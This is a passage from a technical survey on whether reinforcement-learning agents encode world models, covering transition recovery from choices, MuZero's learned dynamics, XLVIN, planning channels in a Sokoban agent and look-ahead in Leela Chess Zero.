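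In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four positions in this environment and another on four velocities, then extracted a model from each. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, which Letcher and colleagues take as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But both extractions used the same type of network and the same settings, so the models' shared errors may come from the extraction procedure rather than the agents.

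To compare performance with model accuracy, they trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes and ten random starting points for each. An agent's return had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of its extracted model and 0.95 with the return of policies computed in that model for unseen goals. Larger networks could improve both performance and accuracy without one causing the other. The comparison covers only Reacher, and the evidence is limited to agents that learn Q-values and observe the full state.

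### Recovering probabilities from choices

Many agents output only actions. A choice shows which of two options an agent prefers but not by how much, so researchers have to design goals that let them estimate transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that this is possible for any agent that is competent at a sufficiently varied set of goals, however it was trained.

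The theorem covers finite environments with at least two actions, where the agent observes the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A basic goal is a set of acceptable states and actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of basic goals, and its depth is the length of the list. A composite goal is a set of sequential goals, and the agent succeeds by achieving any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer.

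The agent receives a goal $\psi$ and the history so far, and chooses an action. Richens and colleagues assume that its policy $\pi$ satisfies a regret bound for every composite goal of depth at most $n$:

$$\Pr(\psi\mid\pi)\ge(1-\delta)\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\psi\mid\pi').$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible policy. The assumption does not refer to a model or to planning.

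Suppose left at A is unreliable and leads to B with probability $p=0.3$ and otherwise to C, and that D leads back to A so the agent can try again. To estimate $p$, the researcher offers the agent two alternatives, both of which involve taking left at A $N$ times:

- start with left, then reach B in at most $k$ of the $N$ attempts;
- start with right, then reach B in more than $k$ of them.

The first action commits the agent to one alternative. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the agent can always return to A for another attempt, so the best policy picks the more likely alternative. For $N=10$, the chance of at most two successes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal agent therefore starts with right for $k=2$ and with left for $k=3$. The estimated transition probability is $(k^*-\tfrac12)/N$, where $k^*$ is the value of $k$ at which the choice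 switches. Here $k^*=3$, so the estimate is 0.25. With 100 attempts, the choice switches at 30 and the estimate is 0.295. The researcher repeats this for every state, action and next state.

An imperfect agent may switch somewhat too early or too late. Since $N$ attempts require a goal of depth $2N+1$, Richens and colleagues obtain the bound

$$\bigl|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

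For $p=0.3$, $n=201$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.048. For any $\delta$ below 1, the estimate can be arbitrarily accurate if the agent can handle deep enough goals. However, the bound is weak for rare transitions. With the same $n$ and $\delta$, it permits an error of 0.0033 for a transition with probability 0.001, so the agent may encode nothing about that transition.

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Suppose an agent always chooses left when its goal is to be in B at the next step. This is optimal if left always leads to B and right never does, but also if both lead to B half the time, or hardly ever. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals puts no limits on any transition probability. Q-values for immediate outcomes would be more informative, because they give each action a number instead of only showing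 which action the agent prefers.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For goals of depth up to 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. For depths up to 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Every agent violated the regret bound by failing completely at some goals, but the procedure still worked fairly well on average. Because these agents estimated a transition model from experience and planned with it, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has. It does not show that agents without an explicit model acquire one.

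### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. When an agent randomises its first action, the researcher looks at which alternative it chooses more often. An agent that always tosses a coin would still succeed half as often as an optimal one, whatever $p$ is, so the extension requires $\delta$ to be below one half. With $N$ attempts, the error is at most

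$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}}+\frac{2L}{3N}+\frac1N,\qquad L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For $p=0.3$, $N=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals that the agent must master. The original goals combine very many sequences, one for every acceptable order of successes and failures. For agents that don't randomise, a choice between two sequences is enough, such as one success or several failures in a row. If $p=0.3$, an optimal agent prefers three failures to one success, because $0.7^3=0.343$, but prefers one success to four failures, because $0.7^4=0.240$. These two choices place $p$ between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer sequences, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ rate in the original theorem's general bound.

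The extension to hidden states is less informative than it sounds. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After the first action, moving at random is optimal, since there is no time limit and a random walk eventually makes all the required attempts. The agent therefore only has to know $p$ and work out which alternative is more likely, without inferring where it is or planning a route. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false, and that if goals referred to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying environment. The theorem also leaves open how an agent that cannot distinguish any states would learn $p$.

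### When many tasks favour hidden variables

These results concern what an agent's outputs determine, regardless of what happens inside it. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask when training on many tasks should lead a network to represent the hidden variables that generate its data, such as the board behind a list of moves. They call these variables a world model, so their theory is about states rather than transitions.

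Fitting the data perfectly doesn't guarantee that a network recovers these variables, because many other representations fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that training favours simple solutions. They write every variable as a set of bits with values $+1$ and $-1$, so that any function of them is a weighted sum of products of bits. The degree of the function is the number of bits in its largest product, so $x_1+x_2$ has degree 1 and $x_1x_2x_3$ has degree 3. If a stage of a network has several outputs, its degree is the sum of their degrees, and the total degree of a two-stage network is the sum of the degrees of both stages.

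For a single task, a direct solution never has a higher total degree than one that first recovers the hidden variables, so a preference for simplicity gives the network no reason to recover them. With several tasks, the network can compute the hidden variables once and use them for all. If there are $d$ hidden bits, and recovering them lowers the degree of task $i$ by $c_i$, then

$$\text{degree of separate solutions}-\text{degree of shared solution}\;\ge\;\sum_i c_i-d^2 .$$

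With three hidden bits and a reduction of 1 per task, ten tasks are enough to make the shared solution simpler. The paper's main result is that, under mild assumptions, the simplest solution recovers the true hidden variables if the tasks also tend to have a low degree, though this depends on the network's architecture.

The theorem helps explain why training on many goals might lead a network to represent the state, and it concerns a representation inside the network rather than one a researcher calculates afterwards. But it describes the lowest-degree solution, and real training only tends towards such solutions.

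### From recoverable to encoded

There is a good argument that accurate recovery reveals something about the agent. The procedures receive no data from the environment, so detailed and correct information about its transitions must come from the agent's outputs. Older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's from the 1950s, instead attribute beliefs to an agent to explain its choices. Richens and colleagues point out that one could assign a world model in that way even to an agent that acts at random. In their own procedure, the agent's first action reveals its preference before it has observed any transition, so it cannot have learned the probabilities from the history. They conclude that the activations of any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of those activations.

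This conclusion is correct if "encode" means that the activations contain enough information to determine the transitions. But they may not represent the transitions in a form that the network can use. Suppose an agent consists only of a table of Q-values for entering D and entering B. The table lists 0.9 and 1 for left at A, but no entry identifies B as the next state. To identify it, one has to compute the columns of $M$ and find the one that matches these values. Likewise, when $N$ is 10, the agent's choices for $k$ from 1 to 10 are "right" twice and "left" eight times. To get the estimate of 0.25 from these choices, the researcher has to know how they relate to a binomial distribution.

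The number of possible goals makes an internal model more plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish that a capable agent has one. Composite goals grow doubly exponentially in number with their depth, so a network of realistic size that handled them all couldn't store its answers in a table. It would have to compute them from something more compact, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. However, the proof uses only about $n$ goals for each transition, few enough to fit in a table. A compact solution could also take another form, such as a rule that compares the chances of whole sequences without representing single steps.

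Recovery procedures resemble complicated probes in this respect, because P-learning solves equations using a list of possible states, the true rewards and sometimes the permitted next states. Similar controls would therefore be useful, such as starting from several guesses or applying the procedure to an untrained agent. The FourRooms experiments partly provide the second control, because the error in the extracted transitions fell to zero only as the agent trained.

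The theorems also don't show where in a network the information is or whether anything uses it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the model is used, for example in planning. Their procedure can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly with it, though probing might still find it.

They also argue that interventions risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to behave sensibly after an edit to its represented state is close to assuming from the start that it has a causal world model. But an intervention can fail, as some of the edits to maze-solving transformers did, so experimenters don't have to assume the result.

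Interventions can also distinguish agents that P-learning cannot. Suppose one agent stores the table of Q-values, while another stores where each action leads and calculates the same Q-values when needed. P-learning returns the same transitions for both, but only the second agent has a record of transitions that an experimenter can change. If the experimenter changes that record so that left leads to C, the agent's Q-values for left at A will change from (0.9, 1) to (0.9, 0).

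## Networks built to plan and the source of their transitions

Some networks have a component designed to record where actions lead and a procedure that uses this record to plan. Evidence of an implicit world model depends on how the component got its contents, not on its existence, because a designer put it there. The designer can train the component only on the network's task performance, train it on observed transitions, or supply the transitions as input.

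### Value iteration as a convolution

Value iteration is an algorithm that finds the best achievable values by repeating

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\Bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_n(s')\Bigr].$$

In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built this loop into a convolutional network, which applies the same small table of weights, called a kernel, at every position of a grid. Each action has a kernel that computes the action's Q-value in every cell from the rewards and values of nearby cells. The network keeps the largest Q-value in each cell as the cell's new value and repeats this a fixed number of times. The kernel weights act as discounted transition probabilities. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the correct kernel for "move right" gives a weight of 0.9 to the value of the cell on the right and 0 to the values of all other cells.

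A second learned component turns a picture of the maze into a reward for each cell. In the main experiments, Tamar and colleagues trained the whole network to imitate optimal moves, with no loss term for predicting the next position. The table gives the percentage of routes through new mazes that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

| Grid size | Value iteration network | Ordinary convolutional network |
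|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6 | 97.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3 | 87.6 |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0 | 74.2 |

When they trained on rewards instead, the figures for 16 × 16 mazes were 82.5% and 33.1%.

These networks plan well with incorrect transitions. A kernel is the same in every cell, so it cannot represent a wall. If "move right" leads one cell to the right in open space, it also leads into an obstacle when one is there. The learned rewards compensate for this. They are strongly negative at obstacles, slightly negative in open cells and positive at the goal, so the best plan goes around obstacles. P-learning could recover transitions from values partly because it was given the true rewards. These networks learn both the transitions and the rewards, and either can compensate for errors in the other.

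Tamar and colleagues found that the network's values rose towards the goal along routes around the obstacles, which is good evidence that it plans. But Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2020) point out in *XLVIN* that training does not explicitly reward such a network for performing value iteration, so it could use its planning component for something else. Repeating the same update does help. When Tamar and colleagues gave each repetition its own kernels, success on 16 × 16 mazes fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, or from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data. However, the repetition is built into the architecture rather than learned.

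### MuZero's dynamics network

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, can represent transitions that differ from state to state. It has three learned functions:

$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k).$$

MuZero's representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a reward and a new hidden state. The prediction function $f$ gives a policy and a value for any hidden state. MuZero uses all three in a tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions before choosing an action.

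The dynamics function is an update on encodings, like $U$ in the earlier consistency check, and the network itself computes it. For each of five simulated steps, the training loss compares only the predicted reward, value and policy with their targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received, and the policy target comes from a search at the real later state. The loss doesn't require the update's output to match the encoding of the real next state.

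The policy target can contain more information about the next state than the value target does. In the four-state environment, B and C have the same value when the goal is D, but the policy is "right" in B and "left" in C. MuZero therefore has to predict a different policy after each action at A, so its dynamics function must represent B and C differently. It can still use the same representation for states that have the same rewards, values and policies from then on.

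In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero matched the playing strength of AlphaZero, which was given the rules. In Go, its search with learned dynamics performed as well as AlphaZero's search with perfect dynamics at up to 10 seconds per move, although searches during training took only about 0.1 seconds per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search helped less in Atari games, where performance levelled off at around 100 simulations per move.

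### Where the learned dynamics fail

A search can perform well with inaccurate dynamics if it avoids the actions for which they are inaccurate. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this in two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted rewards that MuZero predicted with those that the environment would give:

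$$\text{error}=\Bigl|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r^{\text{real}}_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r^{\text{predicted}}_{t+k}\Bigr|.$$

The error was close to zero over short horizons $h$ but grew as $h$ increased, even for MuZero's own policy. It was also larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. If the search finds a better policy, such a model may not rate it as better.

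MuZero's search partly hides this weakness. At each simulated state $z$, it tries the action with the highest

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action, $c$ is a weighting factor, and $\pi$ is the policy prior, the policy that $f$ predicts. An action with a low prior gets little attention, and these are the actions for which the dynamics are least accurate.

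He and colleagues then gave all actions an equal prior. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, the search failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the real environment's dynamics. When they restored the learned prior, planning improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. For this comparison, they replaced the value network's estimates with random simulated play, so errors in the value network cannot explain the failures. But their error measure covers only rewards, and a hidden state could contain the correct next position even if MuZero predicted the wrong reward from it.

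Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a separate weakness in MuZero's value network. When they replaced the agent's search with one that tried all actions systematically, performance collapsed, even with the real simulator in place of the learned dynamics. They attribute this to inaccurate values for actions that the policy rarely takes. MuZero therefore depends on its policy prior for two reasons, and a failed search doesn't by itself show that the learned dynamics are wrong.

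The same experiments suggest that an agent can score well without accurate dynamics, which makes MuZero's scores weak evidence that it learned them. Across eight tasks, agents trained with search kept a median of 90.3% of their full performance when they acted without it. In a related test, using the real simulator for larger searches improved performance by a median of only about two percentage points.

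Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to predict future observations in two puzzle and maze games and three control tasks. Final performance hardly changed, although performance began to rise sooner in all but one task and the learned dynamics became somewhat more accurate. The clearest difference was in Acrobot, where an agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. A version of MuZero that used search only to compute its training targets earned no reward unless it was also trained to predict observations. In that case, training on rewards, values and policies alone had not produced useful dynamics.

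### Decoding imagined states

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into boards or screens so they could see what the states contain. They studied Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They decoded the hidden states after MuZero had simulated several moves and compared the results with what the real game would show after the same moves.

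In the two board games, the decoded boards were accurate after a few simulated moves but blurry after 20. Even when MuZero simulated a whole game from its first move, the decoded boards broadly followed the real ones. In the Atari games, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones over five steps, the length of the simulations in training, but not over whole games. Decoding was worst for small moving objects, and in Breakout the decoder could not show the ball even before any simulation.

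Illegal moves also test whether the dynamics contain the rules. The Gomoku search tree included moves onto occupied points and moves after one side had already won. The boards decoded after these moves were blurry, so the dynamics had no clear result for an illegal move. However, planning only requires MuZero to retain who won, and its predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end of the game.

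Guei and colleagues also found a reason the search tolerates errors. In Go, some simulated values were too high and others too low, so their average was more accurate than a single estimate. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but averaging didn't prevent performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman from falling when the search reached thousands of simulations.

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with MuZero, using a state-prediction loss that compared the decoded observations with the real ones at every simulated step. Their results therefore do not show that MuZero's usual training produces decodable boards. For the Atari games, they added a consistency loss that trains each simulated hidden state to match the encoding of the real later observation, which directly enforces the match that the consistency check tests.

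The effect of the added losses seems to depend on the game. In Go, the decoded current board was still clear when the decoder loss had a tenth of its usual weight, except for misplaced stones in one unusual kind of position. In Breakout, decoded screens were mostly wrong at low weights and much clearer with the consistency loss. Guei and colleagues also cite de Vries and colleagues, who found that MuZero's simulated states often diverge from its encodings of the real observations. These simulated states fail the consistency check, but they could still represent the real states in a different code. One could test this by training MuZero in the ordinary way, freezing its parameters, and then fitting a decoder to its simulated states.

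### XLVIN and a separate loss for transitions

XLVIN divides planning between a component that learns the environment's transitions and one that knows how to use them. An encoder $z$ turns each state into a vector, and a transition network $\Delta$ predicts how an action moves this vector. For an observed transition from $s$ to $s'$ and a randomly chosen other state $\tilde s$, the loss is

$$d\bigl(z(s)+\Delta(z(s),a),\,z(s')\bigr)+\max\bigl(0,\;\xi-d(z(\tilde s),z(s'))\bigr),$$

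where $d$ is a distance and $\xi$ is a margin. The first term trains the network to satisfy the consistency check. The second keeps the encodings from collapsing to a single point, as a similar term did for van der Pol and colleagues. This is a state-prediction loss, even though it compares encodings rather than images.

XLVIN predicts the state that each action would lead to from the current state, then repeats this from each predicted state, for up to four steps in the experiments. The predicted states become nodes in a small graph. A message-passing network called the executor then passes information back through this graph to the current state. The executor's structure suits the task because value iteration also updates each state from the states it leads to.

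The executor learns this procedure separately. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021) generated random environments, ran value iteration on them, and trained a graph network to predict each round of values from the previous one. They kept the middle part of this network as the executor and fixed its parameters. The executor works on vectors rather than single numbers, which makes it less sensitive to a badly estimated reward or value.

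The table compares average scores (higher is better) after very little experience. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method without a transition model. Like XLVIN, ATreeC plans with predicted states, but it first reduces each one to a reward and a value.

| Task | Sequences of experience | PPO | ATreeC | XLVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 10 | 104.6 | 117.1 | 199.2 |
| Acrobot | 100 | −500.0 | −500.0 | −353.1 |
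| MountainCar | 100 | −200.0 | −200.0 | −185.6 |
| LunarLander | 250 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

The same executor worked in all four tasks and in Atari games, although it had trained only on random graphs. Its parameters therefore contain a general procedure, like those of the networks that learned the Bellman-Ford step. Anything specific to a task must be in the other components.

Deac and colleagues also examined XLVIN in 8 × 8 mazes. After training on transitions alone, before any rewards, the encodings of the maze's cells already formed a grid. After training on rewards as well, they were also arranged by distance from the goal. Unlike in MuZero, the layout of the environment came from the transition loss, and rewards then reshaped it.

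A linear probe predicted the true value of each cell with an $R^2$ of about 0.85 from the encoder's output and nearly 1 from the executor's. This fits the intended roles of the two modules, but XLVIN also has an output trained to predict values from both vectors, so the probe's success is partly a result of that training. The probe also doesn't test whether the predicted graph has the right edges.

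### Transitions supplied as input

A planner doesn't need to learn transitions if it is given them. Tamar and colleagues built a version of their network that finds pages on a simplified Wikipedia. It planned on a small graph of categories whose links they fixed in advance, and learned only which pages were relevant and how to use the plan. Starting from the main page, it succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 searches, compared with 1,025 for a network without planning. From random pages, where the right route may first lead up to a broader category, it succeeded on 346 of 4,000, compared with 304.

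A graph-attention planner can receive transition probabilities through its attention scores. If $e_{ss'}$ is the learned score between two states, adding the logarithm of the transition probability gives the attention weight

$$w_{ss'}=\frac{\exp\bigl(e_{ss'}+\log T(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)}{\sum_u\exp\bigl(e_{su}+\log T(u\mid s,a)\bigr)}=\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{e_{ss'}}}{\sum_u T(u\mid s,a)\,e^{e_{su}}}.$$

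An impossible transition gets a weight of zero. If all learned scores are equal, the weights are exactly the transition probabilities, and the head can compute the average next value that value iteration needs. Suppose an action at A leads to B with probability 0.3 and to C with probability 0.7. Equal scores give weights of 0.3 and 0.7, but if the score for B is higher by $\log 2$, the weights become about 0.46 and 0.54. Attention in such a planner closely matches the transitions because the input supplies them, and training can only move the weights away from the transition probabilities.

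Transitions can also arrive as examples in the context. Temporal-difference learning estimates values from such examples by repeatedly reducing the difference between a state's value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A transformer can do this while it processes its input, without changing its parameters. Let example $i$ contain a vector $\phi_i$ for its starting state, a vector $\phi_i'$ for its next state, and a number $y_i$ that starts as the reward. An attention layer without the softmax can compute

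$$y_i\leftarrow y_i+\alpha\sum_j\bigl[\phi_j\cdot(\gamma\phi_i'-\phi_i)\bigr]\,y_j .$$

The expression in square brackets is the attention weight, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each layer performs one round of temporal-difference learning, and $y_i$ is the error remaining on example $i$. To get a state's value, one adds a final token that has the state as $\phi$ and zeros for the next state and reward, and that does not influence the other tokens. This token's $y$ then becomes the negative of the estimated value.

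In a case with the examples "A to B, reward 0" and "B to D, reward 1", A and B each have their own direction, D is all zeros because it is terminal, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. In the first layer, the first example attends to the second with a weight of 0.9 because it ends in B, where the second begins. This raises the first example's error to 0.9. In the second layer, the query token for A receives this error, and the estimated value of A becomes 0.9, which is correct. The attention weights therefore record how the examples connect, and the parameters contain only the rule for comparing them.

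A network that receives transitions as input can plan well whether or not it has also stored some, so its errors can be more informative. If a network trained on one environment then receives different transitions but still plans as if the old ones applied, its parameters must encode something about the old environment. That could be the transitions themselves or only a tendency to choose certain actions, and changing the goal as well would help distinguish the two.

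## Agents trained on rewards, game results or demonstrations

MuZero and XLVIN plan with a component dedicated to transitions. Many other agents have no such component and turn an observation directly into an action or a value. If one of them seems to look ahead, its network may contain a plan, a set of values or a transition rule. In the four-state environment, a plan such as "left at A, then right at B" describes only what the agent will do. Values such as 0.9 for A and 1 for B describe only how much reward will follow. A transition rule such as "left leads from A to B, and right leads from A to C" also describes the results of actions that the agent doesn't intend to take.

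### A plan on the Sokoban grid

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two studies examine agents that use the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an architecture Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network runs all three layers three times before each move. The layers are recurrent, so they carry information from one run to the next. The agents learn from rewards and are not trained to predict future states.

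Each layer updates the squares with 3 × 3 convolutions. If $h_i$ is the vector at square $i$, a convolution computes

$$z_i=\sum_{\delta}K_\delta\,h_{i+\delta},$$

where $\delta$ runs over the nine offsets from a square to itself and its neighbours, and each $K_\delta$ is a matrix of parameters. This is message passing on a grid, and $K_\delta h_{i+\delta}$ is the message from the neighbour at offset $\delta$. All squares share the same nine matrices, but a message from the left passes through a different matrix from a message from the right. The parameters can therefore store a rule such as "a box pushed right arrives one square to the right", and the rule then applies everywhere on the grid.

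Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw observation. Probes given only the activations at the square itself did almost as well as probes also given those at neighbouring squares, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

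Across the whole grid, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. In some levels, the predicted route first led somewhere impassable and then changed.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, when the edits concerned its own path, and in 56% to 81% when they concerned a box's path. With random vectors of similar length, it did so in at most 34% of cases.

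The edits are good evidence that the network uses a stored plan. But the probes' labels come from what the agent later did, so they give no information about moves it rejected. The network could also produce connected routes because it has learned what typical solutions look like. Finding out whether it contains a rule for where a push leads requires examining how it builds the routes.

### Kernels that encode where a move leads

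Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan can be read without a probe. The network stores 96 numbers for each square, and a channel is one of these numbers taken across all squares. Many channels correspond to a direction. For example, a high value in a box-right channel at a given square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 59 channels as path channels, which record future movements of the boxes, the agent or both. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

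They tested the labels by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channels from the current observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. The groups differ in size, but doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

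They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| Edited activations | Agent took the intended action |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over all squares | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Direction from a linear probe, box movement | 82.5% |
| Direction from a linear probe, agent movement | 20.7% |

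The next-action channels feed almost directly into the output, so their high scores are weak evidence about planning. The box-movement result is more informative. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't.

The evidence about transitions comes from the kernels between path channels. In the simplest case, a box stands a few squares to the left of a target in an open row. The network first activates the box-right channel next to the box and next to the target. One square at a time, a forward kernel then extends the segment at the box to the right and a backward kernel extends the segment at the target to the left, until the two meet. Each direction has its own pair of kernels, which shift activation along that direction. Weaker kernels pass activation from one direction's channel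 to another's, so a route normally turns only when it cannot continue straight.

Obstacles add negative values to the path channels, which stops a route from extending into a wall. The same kernels carry these negative values back along the route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can take over. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in cases where a plan had lost more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. In one level, the same change produced a plan that went through a wall.

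Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels as part of a learned transition model. They found the part that encodes how each direction changes position and that walls block movement. Another kernel copies a planned downward push into an agent channel one square higher, where the agent has to stand to make the push. All of this is in the parameters and applies to any level. The architecture helped considerably, because a convolution can only combine nearby squares and must treat all squares alike. Training had to find which shift belongs to which direction.

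These kernels resemble the update $U$ in the consistency check, and the network computes them itself. But they move a plan's activation from square to square, not a box on a represented board. When the agent makes a real push, the new observation removes the completed step from the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues don't identify any component that produces the whole board after a move. Such a board would have to show, for example, that a box in its new position blocks another box's route.

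The path channels also behave somewhat like values, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them, but they don't reflect the agent's penalty of 0.1 per step. In a normal level, the network chooses the shorter route because that route's segments meet sooner. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, each two squares short of the target, it chose the 13-step route over the 7-step one.

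If the kernels contain a general rule, they should also work over distances that never occurred in training. The agent, trained on 10 × 10 grids, solved one maze-like level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40, because the activations faded as the route grew. Multiplying the kernels that update the network's stored values by a constant factor allowed it to solve the 40 × 40 version. Taufeeque and colleagues give this factor as 1.4 in their main account but 1.2 in the details, where they report that 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop.

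This is evidence of a local rule rather than a collection of memorised routes, with two qualifications. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so the improvement isn't specific to them. The original output layer works only on 10 × 10 grids, so a small separate classifier decoded the agent's actions from the last layer.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues found these with an automatic labelling method that agreed only moderately with their manual labels (an F1 score of 73.7%). Their account of the main network also doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

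### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The version researchers have examined is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each of the 64 squares is a token, and every square can attend to every other. The network receives the current board, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the position from a list of moves.

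The network is not trained on rewards alone. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), its move probabilities are trained to match how often a tree search visited each move, and its value estimate is trained to match the result of the game. Neither target is a future board, but the visit counts reflect the consequences of many moves that the search examined. The network therefore learns to reproduce in one pass what the search found by exploring many positions.

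Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without its search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. The best line in each puzzle has at least three moves, counting both sides, so the third is the network's move after the opponent's reply.

They changed each board slightly so that the correct first move was different, then patched activations from the changed board into the original run, one square at a time. The square where the piece lands on the third move had an unusually large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, had an average effect of only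 0.55.

A probe given the landing square of the first move also identified the landing square of the third with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random parameters. One attention head often carries information from the later square to the earlier one. Setting the single attention weight between these squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

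The third move on its own is part of a stored plan, so heads whose attention follows how pieces move are stronger evidence for a transition rule. Jenner and colleagues found that in 22 of the network's 360 heads, squares attend mainly to squares a knight's move away. They found 27 such heads for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could work out what it would attack from there before the rook has moved.

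To test this, Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, except back to the square the piece came from. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. The network therefore applies a particular piece's movement rules to a position that hasn't been reached yet.

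The network was given some of these rules. For each square, its input already lists the squares that some type of piece could reach in one move, and the output layer removes illegal moves. The network still had to learn which of the listed squares each type of piece can reach. The experiments don't show that it represents the full board after a capture and a reply. Patching the square where the opponent's reply lands had no comparable effect, possibly because the reply was obvious in most of these puzzles.

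*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move was more accurate on the trained network than on a random one, but its accuracy was low, so the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

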